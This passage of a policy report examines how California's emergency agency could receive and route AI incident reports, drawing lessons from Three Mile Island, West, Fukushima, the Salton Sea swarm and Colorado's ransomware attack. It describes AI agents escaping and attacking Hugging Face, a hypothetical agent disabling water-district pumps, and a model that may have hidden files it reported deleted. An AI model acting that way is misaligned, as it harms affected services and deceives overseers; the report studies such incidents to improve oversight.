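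Plants also classify emergencies by counting damaged barriers. Three barriers keep radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. Roughly, damage to the cladding or the cooling system means an alert, damage to two barriers means a site area emergency, and the loss of two with the third in danger means a general emergency. Counting barriers would be harder for AI developers than for American nuclear plants, which all have the same three barriers and instruments to monitor them.

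The official who takes a nuclear plant's call needs to know only the emergency level and the matching page of the emergency plan. This gives the plant considerable power, because it chooses the level itself, just as an AI developer decides whether an incident is reportable under SB 53. But the plant applies written conditions that the NRC has reviewed in advance, and NRC inspectors work at the site.

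Plant operators needed time to learn the system. In a 1983 notice, the NRC reported that many had not fully understood that they should base their advice on the state of the core and the containment, and so could recommend an evacuation before any radiation escaped. In *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), the NRC was still adapting the system to armed attacks, which differ from the accidents that operators usually rehearse.

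No American nuclear plant has declared a general emergency, the highest emergency level, since the NRC set the criteria, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Operators have used that level only in exercises, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real accident.

### West, Texas, 2013

West Fertilizer Company stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire, in a wooden building in the small town of West, Texas. EPCRA, the right-to-know law for chemicals, required the company to file a yearly inventory, and its filing for 2012 listed up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. The authorities had this key fact months before the explosion in April 2013.

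On the evening of 17 April 2013 a building at the West Fertilizer Company caught fire, and volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About 20 minutes after the first call, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people.

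The firefighters did not know that the ammonium nitrate could explode, according to a summary of the board's findings by AIHA (2016), an association of workplace-health professionals. Nobody had turned the inventory into an instruction such as "if this building burns, keep everyone half a mile away". The board found that the lack of planning for the site contributed to the responders' deaths, as did poor training in hazardous materials and the lack of an incident command system, the standard arrangement for deciding who is in charge.

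The planning law was partly to blame. EPCRA requires local committees to plan for a list of "extremely hazardous" substances. The list includes the ammonia that the company kept in tanks, but not ammonium nitrate. A planner could therefore have met the requirement by preparing for an ammonia leak.

Looking up the chemical might not have been enough either. Duty officers who are not chemists rely on the *Emergency Response Guidebook* to look up chemicals, but the board found the technical guidance on ammonium nitrate, including the guidebook's, limited and conflicting.

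In 2009, four years before the West explosion, firefighters in Bryan, Texas, let an ammonium nitrate fire burn and evacuated residents. But the board found that the lessons of earlier fires had not reached responders in other towns that stored the chemical. When a fertiliser store burned in Athens, Texas, in 2014, firefighters pulled back and evacuated the neighbourhood, and nobody was hurt. Publicity about the deaths in West probably influenced that decision more than any improvement in the filings did.

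The formal changes were uneven. A 2015 Texas law let fire marshals inspect ammonium nitrate stores. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the fire department in West, Texas, to write procedures for planning ahead at sites with hazardous materials, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. The board later closed that request under its code for an unacceptable action or no response.

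### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radioactive material from an accident would travel. The Japanese government later told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the science ministry had ordered SPEEDI's operators to switch it to emergency mode at 4:40 that afternoon.

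SPEEDI normally starts from data on how much radioactive material is leaving a reactor, but those data were not arriving, so the operators assumed a release of one becquerel an hour. The real release was more than a trillion times larger.

A forecast made this way can show which direction the radiation will travel, but not what dose anyone will receive. In the model, doubling the release doubles the radiation everywhere, so if the predicted level in one village is ten times that in another, the ratio holds for a release of any size under the same weather. The forecast does not help with timing, because where the radiation goes depends on the wind when it is released.

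The government ordered evacuations by distance from the plant, extending the radius to 20 kilometres by the evening of 12 March. Some people moved into the path of the radiation. Kazushige Takahashi, a resident interviewed for *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, had assumed that officials would give evacuation instructions if there was any danger, but he later learned that their orders had sent his family in the same direction as the plume.

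The inquiries disagreed about whether officials should have used the SPEEDI forecasts to plan the evacuation. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan records that the government's investigation committee, a private commission and the government's report to the international agency all concluded that they should have. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament, NAIIC (2012), thought the forecasts had limited value for such decisions.

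Both conclusions are defensible. With no data on the release, an official who relied on a forecast could have sent people along a road that the wind covered with fallout six hours later. But drawing a circle also assumes that the radiation will spread evenly in every direction, which was almost certain to be wrong. Iwasaki (2013) reports that uncertainty was one reason the government hesitated to disclose the forecasts. He argues that such models still give much better information than circles about where low levels of contamination will spread, as long as users understand their limits.

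Uncertainty in the forecasts does not explain how officials handled the measurements. On the evening of 15 March, a ministry monitoring car in the town of Namie recorded 330 microsieverts an hour. Three hours outdoors at that rate gives a person about 1,000 microsieverts, the usual annual limit for a member of the public. According to the government inquiry's final report, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, ministry officials recognised that they might have to explain how dangerous this was and whether people should leave, but they doubted that they could evaluate the data on their own.

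Under the plans, Fukushima prefecture was to monitor radiation, and the secretariat of the emergency headquarters was to pass the readings to the Nuclear Safety Commission and other agencies, according to the inquiry's interim report from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The ministry still had an alarming reading and no settled view of who should interpret it. On 16 March the government assigned measurement to the ministry and evaluation to the Nuclear Safety Commission.

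Japan has since adopted something closer to the American levels. People living nearest to a plant leave when its condition reaches a set point, before any release. Farther out, officials act on measured radiation. In the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1*, the radiation scientist Hiromi Yamazawa questions whether relying on measurements alone will work. A nuclear emergency is likely to come with another disaster, which may leave too few working instruments and too few people to run them. Nearly all of Fukushima's fixed monitoring stations stopped working in 2011. Yamazawa would use forecasts alongside the measurements.

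### The Salton Sea earthquake swarm, 2016

Cal OES has a standing group of scientists, the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, to advise its director on earthquake warnings the agency cannot evaluate itself. Under the state's earthquake advisory plan, which Snopes' *Earthquake Advisory Issued for Southern California* (2016) quotes, the council meets quickly by conference call when scientists think recent earthquakes may be leading up to a large one.

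At 4:03 a.m. on 26 September 2016, a swarm of small earthquakes began near Bombay Beach, on the Salton Sea in southern California. By the next morning there had been more than 150, three of them above magnitude 4. Emergency managers could see the earthquakes on a map, but they could not judge whether the swarm might set off the nearby San Andreas Fault, whose southern section had not had a major earthquake for over 300 years.

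The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council met by telephone at 8:30 a.m. on 27 September, about 28 hours after the swarm began. Its memorandum, *The Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm of September 2016* (2016), is little more than a page long. The six scientists who signed it estimated a 0.03% to 1.0% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more in the following week. They recommended that local emergency services be told that more earthquakes were possible and that residents keep "a prudent level of earthquake preparedness".

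The top of that range is about 33 times the bottom. The range may be so wide partly because the council used models of foreshocks and aftershocks, in which one earthquake triggers others. *Bombay beach event demonstrates difficulties in earthquake swarm forecasting* (2017) explains that swarms often have a different cause, such as fluid moving through rock. The director did not need a more exact number, because the council's advice would have been sensible at either end of the range, and evacuating southern California would have been unreasonable even at 1%.

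That afternoon Cal OES held a conference call with emergency managers in eight counties and issued a public advisory that ran until 4 October. The advisory ended "without further rumbling", according to *California Issues One-week Earthquake Advisory for San Andreas Fault* (Stein and Jacobson, 2016). Even if the true chance was 1%, 99 of every 100 such advisories would end the same way, so this outcome does not mean the council was wrong.

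Borrego Sun's *Drop, Cover & Hold On* (2016) gave the public the same percentages but wrongly applied them to an earthquake at least as large as the magnitude 4.3 already recorded. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake releases about 11,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.3. The chance of another magnitude 4.3 earthquake was also far higher than 1%, since the swarm had produced two on its first day. Borrego Sun's *Earthquake Advisory Warning Issued* (2016), however, correctly referred to a major earthquake. The mistake probably did no harm, because the advice to prepare was the same in both versions.

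### Colorado's ransomware attack, 2018

On 21 February 2018, ransomware hit the Colorado Department of Transportation, eventually affecting about half of its computers. The attackers entered through a new test server that lacked the state's usual security controls. The state's information technology office led the response for the first ten days. According to Cyberkraft's *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), a reprint of the state's account, a second attack on 1 March turned out to threaten other state systems.

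The governor declared a state of emergency that day, the first by any state over a cyberattack, according to Government Technology. On 3 March the two departments and the state's emergency managers formed a unified command, a group that directs several organisations together. It contained the attack by 8 March and removed the malware a day later. The whole response, including recovery, took about four weeks, and the state paid no ransom.

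Emergency managers do not normally know how to remove malware, and those who responded to Colorado's ransomware attack did not try to. They aligned the technology office's priorities with the transportation department's and timed meetings so that the department heard the latest findings, according to GovCIO Media's *Colorado’s Ransomware Resolution Shows How to Avoid Cyber Catastrophe*. They also drew up a rest schedule and had pallets of water delivered, because some responders had become badly dehydrated. Kevin Klein, the state's director of homeland security and emergency management, said the technical staff had been working 20-hour shifts on junk food, according to BreachExchange's *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster*.

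The technical knowledge came from outside the emergency agency. In TechTarget's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery*, the state's security chief, Deborah Blyth, describes meeting twice a day with cyber specialists from the Colorado National Guard. Federal agencies, four security vendors and an incident response firm also helped. Slides on the response, *How to Analyze Your Resilience*, list exercises held before the attack that included the technology office, the Guard and the state's emergency managers.

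In its summary of the state's after-action report, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019) notes that the technology office had a response plan but had not rehearsed it enough. The plan also lacked a systematic way to handle an escalating incident, and the report recommended agreeing on triggers for escalation. These gaps may be why the emergency managers took over coordination only after ten days. One of the lessons listed in the slides is to "deploy incident command sooner". The attack had also encrypted the network diagrams, so the responders had to redraw them from memory.

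The unified command was probably only one reason that responders contained the attack in five days. They already had ten days' experience of this malware by then, and they had just gained more staff. The state also had offline backups and a divided network before anyone called the emergency managers, and these limited the damage. Good organisation probably helped skilled people work for longer and on the right things.

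Colorado's legislature afterwards provided about $12 million, and the state improved its firewalls and login security. Nevada made more of its arrangements in advance. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025) reports that when ransomware struck in August 2025, the state followed existing playbooks and vendor agreements and recovered in 28 days without paying the ransom. Colorado took about as long, but Nevada's attack affected services across the state, so comparing the two recovery times reveals little about how much the agreements helped.

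### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who translated the information | Was an action attached? | Were experts arranged beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The NRC and the state's radiation bureau, which disagreed | Yes, an evacuation based on a misunderstood reading | Yes, but nobody had settled whose advice prevailed |
| West | Nobody | No | No |
| Fukushima | Nobody at first; the Nuclear Safety Commission from 16 March | No | Yes, but without a clear role in evacuation decisions |
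| Salton Sea | The earthquake council | Yes, telling local agencies and encouraging preparation | Yes, as a standing council |
| Colorado | The technology office, the National Guard and outside specialists | No, the plan had no clear triggers | Partly, through joint exercises |

Having experts was not enough. Japan had some of the best radiation scientists in the world, yet a ministry with many technical staff still hesitated over a reading from its own car. Pennsylvania had two expert bodies, and it would have helped to know that morning which one to believe. California's council avoids conflicting advice by having its scientists settle their differences before sending the director a single memorandum. If they can't agree on a number, they can give a range.

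Japan and California also treated uncertainty differently. Japanese officials held back forecasts they considered unreliable, while California's scientists published a very wide range with advice that suited all of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Japan, because a household loses little by storing water, while a mistaken evacuation can kill hospital patients. But it suggests asking advisers what an official should do across the whole range of possibilities, as well as how likely each one is.

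The inventory at West was accurate and arrived in good time, but it came with no instruction and did little. AI reports could easily fail in the same way. For example, a developer might tell Cal OES that an AI agent can obtain administrator rights on a common kind of hospital software, but the report would do little if nobody at the agency turned it into a warning to hospitals.

Five chosen cases cannot show how often any of these arrangements succeeds. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so the record contains few occasions when an emergency manager read a technical report, understood it and prevented an accident. The cases that ended better are weak evidence that the arrangements worked, because no large earthquake tested California's advisory and Colorado had good backups. The factors in the table also occur together. West lacked a translator, an attached action and experts, so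 it can't show which of the three would have saved the firefighters. The cases are more useful for finding where information fails to get through.

### Where AI differs

AI incidents have no agreed severity scale. A nuclear plant's four levels refer to radiation doses whose effects scientists have studied for decades, and seismologists everywhere use the same magnitudes. California could still borrow the structure of the nuclear levels by writing down conditions in advance, such as "the developer cannot confirm that every copy of the agent has stopped", and assigning an action to each. Choosing actions that help is the difficult part, since the only useful response to an escaped agent may be to tell the owners of certain computer systems to disconnect them.

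There are also few experts who are independent of AI developers. The six people who signed the earthquake memorandum came from universities and government surveys, and none worked for anyone who might be blamed for an earthquake. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the five or so companies that build them. A council that included them would have conflicts of interest, but without them it might know too little about how the systems behave. Academics and independent evaluators could fill some seats, but they may depend on developers for access to models. The National Guard, which Colorado has used, could be another source of experts. According to the Guard, it has had a standing cyber team there, with 39 members shared among four states. Part-time soldiers with civilian technology jobs could bring useful skills, though some may work for AI companies.

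The company that reports an AI incident usually holds most of the evidence. The earthquake council could use measurements from public instruments, Japan's ministry could send out a car, and Colorado owned the infected computers. Even at Three Mile Island, where the power company controlled the reactor's instruments, anyone with a radiation meter could take a reading outside the fence. Cal OES has no such way to observe a developer's test environment. It could ask the organisations an agent entered for their logs, but the logs would not show what the agent had been told to do or whether other copies were still running. An expert panel would need a right, agreed before an incident, to see the developer's transcripts so that it would not have to rely on the company's summary.

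Another difficulty is that the council took 28 hours to meet. That was quick enough for a week-long forecast but would be too slow for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. A panel that met the next morning could help Cal OES decide whether other systems were at risk and what to tell their owners. During the attack, the duty officer would have to rely on instructions written beforehand.

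## Who should receive and sort the reports

When someone reports a chemical spill, officers at Cal OES's warning centre follow prepared instructions. They take down the caller's account and phone the agencies on a list. Very little of this work requires knowledge of chemistry, so the same officers could probably take AI reports, provided they had someone to call who could help.

### A spill call, step by step

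Suppose a refrigeration pipe bursts at a cold-storage warehouse in Fresno and 400 pounds of ammonia escape. Workers hose down the vapour, and some of the water runs into an irrigation canal. The federal reportable quantity for ammonia is 100 pounds, so the manager must immediately call the local hazardous-materials agency or 911, Cal OES's State Warning Center, and the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard staffs.

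The officers ask simple questions. *Reporting Guidance for HazMat Releases*, by Abeel and Anderson, lists what Cal OES needs from a caller: a name, what happened, where and when, the chemical and the amount, any known or expected health effects, medical advice for people exposed, and what the company has done. Beside the chemical's name it adds "have them spell it out", which helps when the person writing it down is not a chemist. An old EPA web page, *How to Report*, gives a similar list for the federal call, including the cause of the release and whether it affected land or water.

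The officer at the State Warning Center then looks up whom to tell. Under the spill-reporting statute, in Counsel Stack's *California § 8589.7*, Cal OES "shall immediately inform" particular agencies, depending on the type of spill. It reports a reportable discharge into a canal to the regional water quality control board, a pipeline fire to the State Fire Marshal, and a marine oil spill to four bodies. Cal OES's *Hazardous Materials Tool Kit* (2014) adds the local health officer and the head of environmental health for spills that reach water. Other agencies can sign an agreement with Cal OES to hear about the kinds of incident that concern them.

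The warehouse must also send a written follow-up within seven days. The form has a box for Cal OES's control number, so staff can match the form to the original call.

Meanwhile, the National Response Center telephones the federal on-scene coordinator, who directs the federal response. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills*, EPA provides the coordinator inland and the Coast Guard provides one on the coast. Fresno is inland, so the call goes to EPA.

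The fire department at the scene usually decides whether the warehouse's neighbours should leave. The officers who answered the telephone do not make that decision. The department can call toxicologists at the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment at any hour for help choosing between sheltering and evacuation, and the Air Resources Board can model where the vapour will drift.

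The U.S. Coast Guard's *Supporting Statement for Report of Oil or Hazardous Substance Discharge* estimates that the National Response Center receives 26,025 reports a year, or about 71 a day. FEMA's training page, *National Response Center (NRC)*, gives a figure of about 30,000 a year. Both figures are close to the number of cyber incident reports that CISA expects. An average call takes 8.5 minutes, passing the report on by telephone takes 12 minutes, and sending a written notice takes one minute. Specialists on a mid-level federal pay grade do the work, which costs the government about $1.6 million a year, or $63 a report. The proposed national hub for AI incidents would have cost at least six times as much, but its staff would also have had to redact reports and share them with other companies.

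### Does the desk only route calls?

The National Response Center says on its website that it is "not a response agency" and that the incident data it publishes are initial reports that no response agency has validated. This suggests that a receiving desk can route reports without diagnosing them.

The desk still has to judge the scale and type of an event, though it leaves questions of chemistry to others. The federal rule in FindLaw's *Notification and communications* requires the centre to evaluate incoming information and immediately warn FEMA of a potential major disaster. An officer who hears that a chemical train is burning beside a school has to recognise how serious that is. The officer also has to put each spill in the right category, because the category determines who gets a call.

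An officer could judge AI reports in the same limited way. The officer wouldn't need to know about AI to see that a hospital without its pharmacy system is more urgent than a developer with a puzzling log file. But an officer handling AI reports would lack much of the support that chemical officers have, which includes toxicologists and on-scene coordinators to call and a statute that names the agencies to notify.

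SB 53 also leaves developers to route the most urgent reports. They must find an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", as Counsel Stack quotes the act. An engineer in San Francisco is unlikely to know who can help a water district in Tulare County, whereas Cal OES works with every county in the state. The act does not require Cal OES to pass on the reports it receives.

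The spill statute is a better model. It makes Cal OES responsible for telling the other state and local agencies, and a company that has reported a spill is not liable if Cal OES fails to tell them. A similar section for AI could list the organisations that Cal OES must tell about each kind of incident, including the owner of any affected system.

### A path for AI reports

Cal OES receives AI reports through a web portal, which suits written accounts but not emergencies. The National Response Center also had an online form, but closed it in February 2014 after a security breach. The site dated from the 1990s, and the centre had no money to replace it. Only about 10% of spill notices came through the form, so the loss was tolerable. An AI portal would be a more attractive target for attackers because its reports may describe unfixed weaknesses. Urgent reports should go to the State Warning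 Center by telephone, on a line that works even when the portal is down.

The officer would ask the seven basic questions about who is calling, what is happening and who can stop it, then ask what the affected system does and where it is in order to route the report. Callers should be able to stay anonymous. The Coast Guard allows this for spills because some callers are reporting a discharge their employer has kept quiet about. Every report, including an anonymous one, would get a control number that the caller could quote later.

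The officer would telephone someone at once if any of these were true:

- a person is in danger;
- a hospital, utility or emergency service has lost some function;
- the event may still be going on in a system that belongs to somebody else.

Other reports could wait until the next working day. If the officer could not tell which kind a report was, they would call an expert rather than wait.

| What the caller describes | Whom the officer tells |
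|---|---|
| An agent has entered an outside computer system | The system's owner, then Cal-CSIC's incident response team |
| A utility, hospital or emergency service is failing | Its emergency line, the county's emergency managers and the agency that regulates it |
| A model has helped someone make a pathogen or poison | The FBI, the state health department and the county health officer |
| Threats, extortion or false tips | The police force concerned |
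| Odd behaviour confined to the developer's own systems | An analyst, the next working day |
| A company has hidden an incident or punished someone for reporting it | The Attorney General |

When an incident belongs in several rows, the officer should tell everyone in all of them. An unnecessary call takes about 12 minutes, but leaving out the organisation that could have stopped the damage would probably do much more harm.

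The officer would also need an expert to call, just as fire departments can call the state's toxicologists. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and more to cover holidays. An on-call rota would be cheaper. Two people could be on call each week, so that if one had ties to the company making the report, the other could take the call. The expert should help the affected organisation work out what to disconnect, whether other copies of the agent could be running, and who else might be exposed, rather than spend the night deciding whether the event qualifies under SB 53.

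### An urgent report

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a developer's security engineer calls the State Warning Center. An AI agent the company is testing has entered the remote-control software of two small water districts in Tulare County and switched off several pumps. The engineer has stopped the agent on the company's machines but thinks a copy may still be running on a rented server.

The officer needs no technical knowledge to see that this is urgent, because a utility has lost some function and the event may not be over. The table lists five organisations to call: the two districts, the county's emergency managers, Cal-CSIC and the State Water Resources Control Board. The officer should add the FBI, because the intrusion may be a crime. At the Coast Guard's average speeds, the officer would finish with the engineer at about 2:19. Six telephone calls in a row would then last until about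 3:30, whereas six written alerts would be out by 2:25. The officer should send the alerts first and then telephone the two districts, because only their staff can run the pumps by hand.

The response would be ordinary emergency work, which Cal OES is good at. The districts could cut off remote access within minutes of hearing from the agency, even if nobody yet knew how the agent had got in. Cal OES could put the districts in direct contact with the engineer, arrange bottled water and portable generators through mutual aid, and help the county warn residents. Cal-CSIC could send responders and ask the California Military Department for more if it ran short.

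Cal OES could not order the developer to shut down the model or make the hosting company disconnect the rented server. A state power to order a shutdown has only been proposed. The officer would have to ask the engineer to contact the hosting company, and ask the FBI to follow up if the company refused. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer might not have had to call anyone, since nobody was hurt.

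### An ambiguous report

Another developer submits a report through the portal. Its staff had told a model to delete some old laboratory protocols from a shared drive, and the model replied that it had done so. A week later, an engineer found a copy in a folder that the company's monitoring did not cover. Two engineers think the model hid the files there, but a third thinks the backup software made the copy and the model had no part in it. Nobody outside the company has seen the files.

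No one is in danger, no service has failed and no outside system is involved, so the report waits for an analyst on Wednesday. The analyst and the on-call expert would want to know which account wrote the copy. If it was the backup software's account, they could close the report. If it was the model's account, they would ask whether the developer had found similar copies elsewhere and whether customers were using the same model. The incident might then meet SB 53's test for deception, although the developer could still argue that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

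Cal OES could ask for the records but probably could not require them. In a declared health emergency involving chemicals, a California health officer can require a company to disclose what it knows about the released material, under penalty of perjury. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no comparable power. Cal OES could send the report to the Attorney General, who can issue a subpoena, but developers might then be less willing to submit doubtful cases.

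For a report like this one, the agency could do little more than ask questions, record the answers under the control number and set a date for an update. It could not responsibly warn anyone, because it would not know what to warn them about. The report might become important if another developer described the same behaviour a month later, but only someone who had read both reports would notice the match.

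### What Cal OES has to work with

Cal OES is a large agency, but few of its staff do work similar to receiving and sorting AI incident reports. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for grants and disaster funding, while $271 million and 533 positions were for emergency management services.

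The most detailed account of Cal-CSIC's capacity is Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), which mainly covers the year to June 2024, well before SB 53. The centre's 2023–24 budget request included 26 positions across incident response, intelligence, forensics and other areas, and the centre was still recruiting for two of them. It issued 111 cyber advisories that year, and its analysts often worked beyond normal hours to answer requests. It expected that analysing threats from generative AI would alone require it to triple its output (a 200% increase), and it made that estimate before it had a new stream of reports to review.

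Hiring is also difficult. The centre says the state's IT job classifications have not kept up with cybersecurity. Cal OES will probably find AI specialists even harder to recruit, since it has to compete for them with the companies whose reports they would read. Still, it has hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*.

In August 2026 Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme inside Cal-CSIC and an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). The programme is meant to use AI to find weaknesses, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. This should help with incidents like the one at the water districts, and the new officers would be obvious people for the duty officer to call. But the programme will not necessarily produce anyone who can decide whether a model deceived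 its developer, which is different work from defending a network with AI.

Cal OES's record with another routing system is a reason for caution. The agency is replacing the state's 911 network, which handles over 25 million calls a year. It expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, mostly on running costs, and the project was expected to finish in 2030. Cal OES paused it in late 2024 after problems at the first 23 dispatch centres, including reported outages and lost or misrouted calls. It blamed the problems partly on the difficulty of resolving faults among four vendors. The committee's staff wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES had omitted or understated significant challenges.

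An AI reporting desk would be far smaller and could use telephones that already work. But it would also depend on several organisations passing information to one another, and they would need to rehearse. Cal-CSIC's own exercise programme held no exercises in 2023–24, although its staff took part in larger ones that other bodies organised. Rehearsing the two reports above would take a morning and would show whether the phone numbers on the list were right.

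### Emergency agency, regulator or neutral body

California's July 2025 draft called for a reporting mechanism "administered by the Attorney General", according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). By September, the Assembly was describing a mechanism run by the state's emergency agency, Cal OES. Under this change, the office that can sue over the reports no longer receives them directly, though Cal OES may still pass them on.

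New York moved in the opposite direction. The RAISE bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent reports to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state's nearest equivalent to Cal OES. The final law will instead send them to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Matias and Zhang write that the law established a body called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. The department has required financial companies to report cyber incidents since 2017, so it has experience reading technical reports and questioning companies about them.

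The European AI Office is also a regulator. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, the office could find the account insufficient and open an investigation. Cal OES could not have done this with the ambiguous report above. The disadvantage is that companies know the office has this power, so their lawyers will review every sentence of a report before sending it.

The federal arrangements are less settled. The White House task force demands immediate disclosure, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies in their October guidance to notify the government. Anthropic contacted each affected agency itself that month and briefed the White House. This can work when the company knows which agencies its model has affected, but it works poorly for an agent whose location is unknown.

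| Recipient | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency agency, such as Cal OES | Answers at any hour and can reach every county | Few people who can assess the technical account |
| Regulator, such as the European AI Office | Can demand more information and order changes | Gives companies a reason to write cautiously |
| Cyber agency, such as CISA | Knows intrusions and can warn other targets | May overlook incidents that involve no intrusion |
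| Neutral body, such as NASA for aviation | Companies and staff have less to fear from candour | Cannot make anyone act |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Engineers at different companies can compare notes quickly | Leaves out the public and most victims |

Cal OES is less neutral than its place in this table suggests, because its cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, has ties to law enforcement. The California Highway Patrol is one of the centre's four core partners, and the centre's incident response team has a duty to assist law enforcement. Its forensics laboratory has already supported federal investigations. These ties are useful when a criminal has attacked a water district, but a developer whose own agent was responsible might prefer to send its engineers' account elsewhere.

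An emergency desk has a further advantage over a regulator because it takes calls from anyone. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should extend beyond developers to the businesses that deploy AI, because the developer of a freely downloadable model often cannot see what happens to it. The manager of a small hospital might never think to report a strange automated login to a financial regulator, but probably already has a number for the county's emergency services, which can call Cal OES.

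The best arrangement would therefore divide the work between Cal OES and a small specialist team. Cal OES should take the first call, because speed and local contacts matter most at that stage. The specialist team should receive the engineers' account and have the right to see the underlying records, but it should have no role in imposing penalties. The team could sit inside Cal OES if it had its own staff and if the law kept its files from Cal-CSIC's police partners. A neutral body would be safer, but California would have to create one, which is unnecessary for a team of five people.

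### Duplicate reports and federal pre-emption

The incident at the water districts could require several reports. From the start of 2027, under a broader Californian threshold and similar rules elsewhere, the developer might have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the European AI Office, and the White House would expect a notice too. If the federal cyber rule covered the water districts, they would also report to CISA. At 20 minutes each, the developer's five notices would take an engineer an hour and 40 minutes on the same night that engineer was trying to find the missing copy. The longer reports would take more work, since lawyers would have to check each one against a different definition.

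Some duplication is useful because CISA could compare the districts' account with the developer's, and either might contain details missing from the other. Sending the developer's account to five offices in five formats adds much less.

Chemical reporting law still requires more than one call, but some calls satisfy more than one duty. Cal OES tells companies that calling the State Warning Center and either the local agency or 911 also meets the federal requirement to notify state and local planners. California, New York and Illinois could similarly agree on one first-notice form and accept copies of it. They could also share a rota of experts who understand the models, since there are only about five frontier developers to report on and each state does not need its own group.

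SB 53 already allows a version of this with the federal government. Cal OES may accept equivalent federal rules or guidance in place of California's own if they are intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then violates California law if it falls short of that standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable. The October guidance is a doubtful candidate because it lets each company set its own severity criteria. CIRCIA is also a poor fit because it requires the organisation that suffered the incident to report it.

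Under this provision, the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. If Cal OES designated a standard that required reports only to a federal agency, the state could lose the information it had passed a law to obtain. Before designating such a standard, Cal OES should get the federal recipient to agree to send it a copy of every report.

Congress could also remove the choice by passing a law that overrides California's reporting requirement. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order itself cannot repeal a state law.

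The effect of cancelling state reporting would depend on what replaced it. A bill that cancelled it without creating a federal duty would return the country to voluntary disclosure, which let the public learn of the 2026 incidents only late and in pieces. A single mandatory federal desk could be better than several state ones, especially for companies, if it also had to pass reports on. The National Response Center, for example, relays spill reports to state emergency commissions as well as federal coordinators. Without a similar duty for AI reports, a federal officer could learn about the pumps in Tulare County and not tell the county's emergency managers.

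## Turning reports into knowledge

A county that hears quickly about its failed pumps can deal with the immediate emergency, but preventing another one requires explaining how the agent got out, fixing the problem, showing that the fix works, and having a way to tell other developers. The first account of an incident seldom contains all this, and it can be badly wrong. People initially thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. Investigators later found that roughly 700 had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

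### After the filing

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review each report a developer files, but does not define "review". The reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives the agency no power to investigate an incident, demand a repair plan or check that the developer carried it out. The Hugging Face breach illustrates what each of these steps could add.

Follow-up questions take the least effort of any step. In July, a useful question would have been whether anyone at OpenAI had seen agents do something similar before. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts that an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). An engineer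 who had not heard about the May sighting would have left it out of a report in good faith, and an analyst at Cal OES could not have spotted the omission by reading the report.

An investigation goes further, because outsiders check the company's account against its records. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people can learn a great deal in a week if the company gives them access. But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact what they published. METR wrote that it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings.

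A corrective plan should state what the company will change, by when, and how it will know that the change worked. OpenAI's report included some possible changes. According to CyberScoop, the company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. It also found that an automatic review system, when tested on records from the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

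These results are encouraging, but the review system's result comes from the incident that prompted the test. Somebody should also try the system on new cases and count its false alarms, since engineers soon ignore a monitor that flags everything. Some months later, they should check that the monitor is still on, because a team in a hurry may have switched it off.

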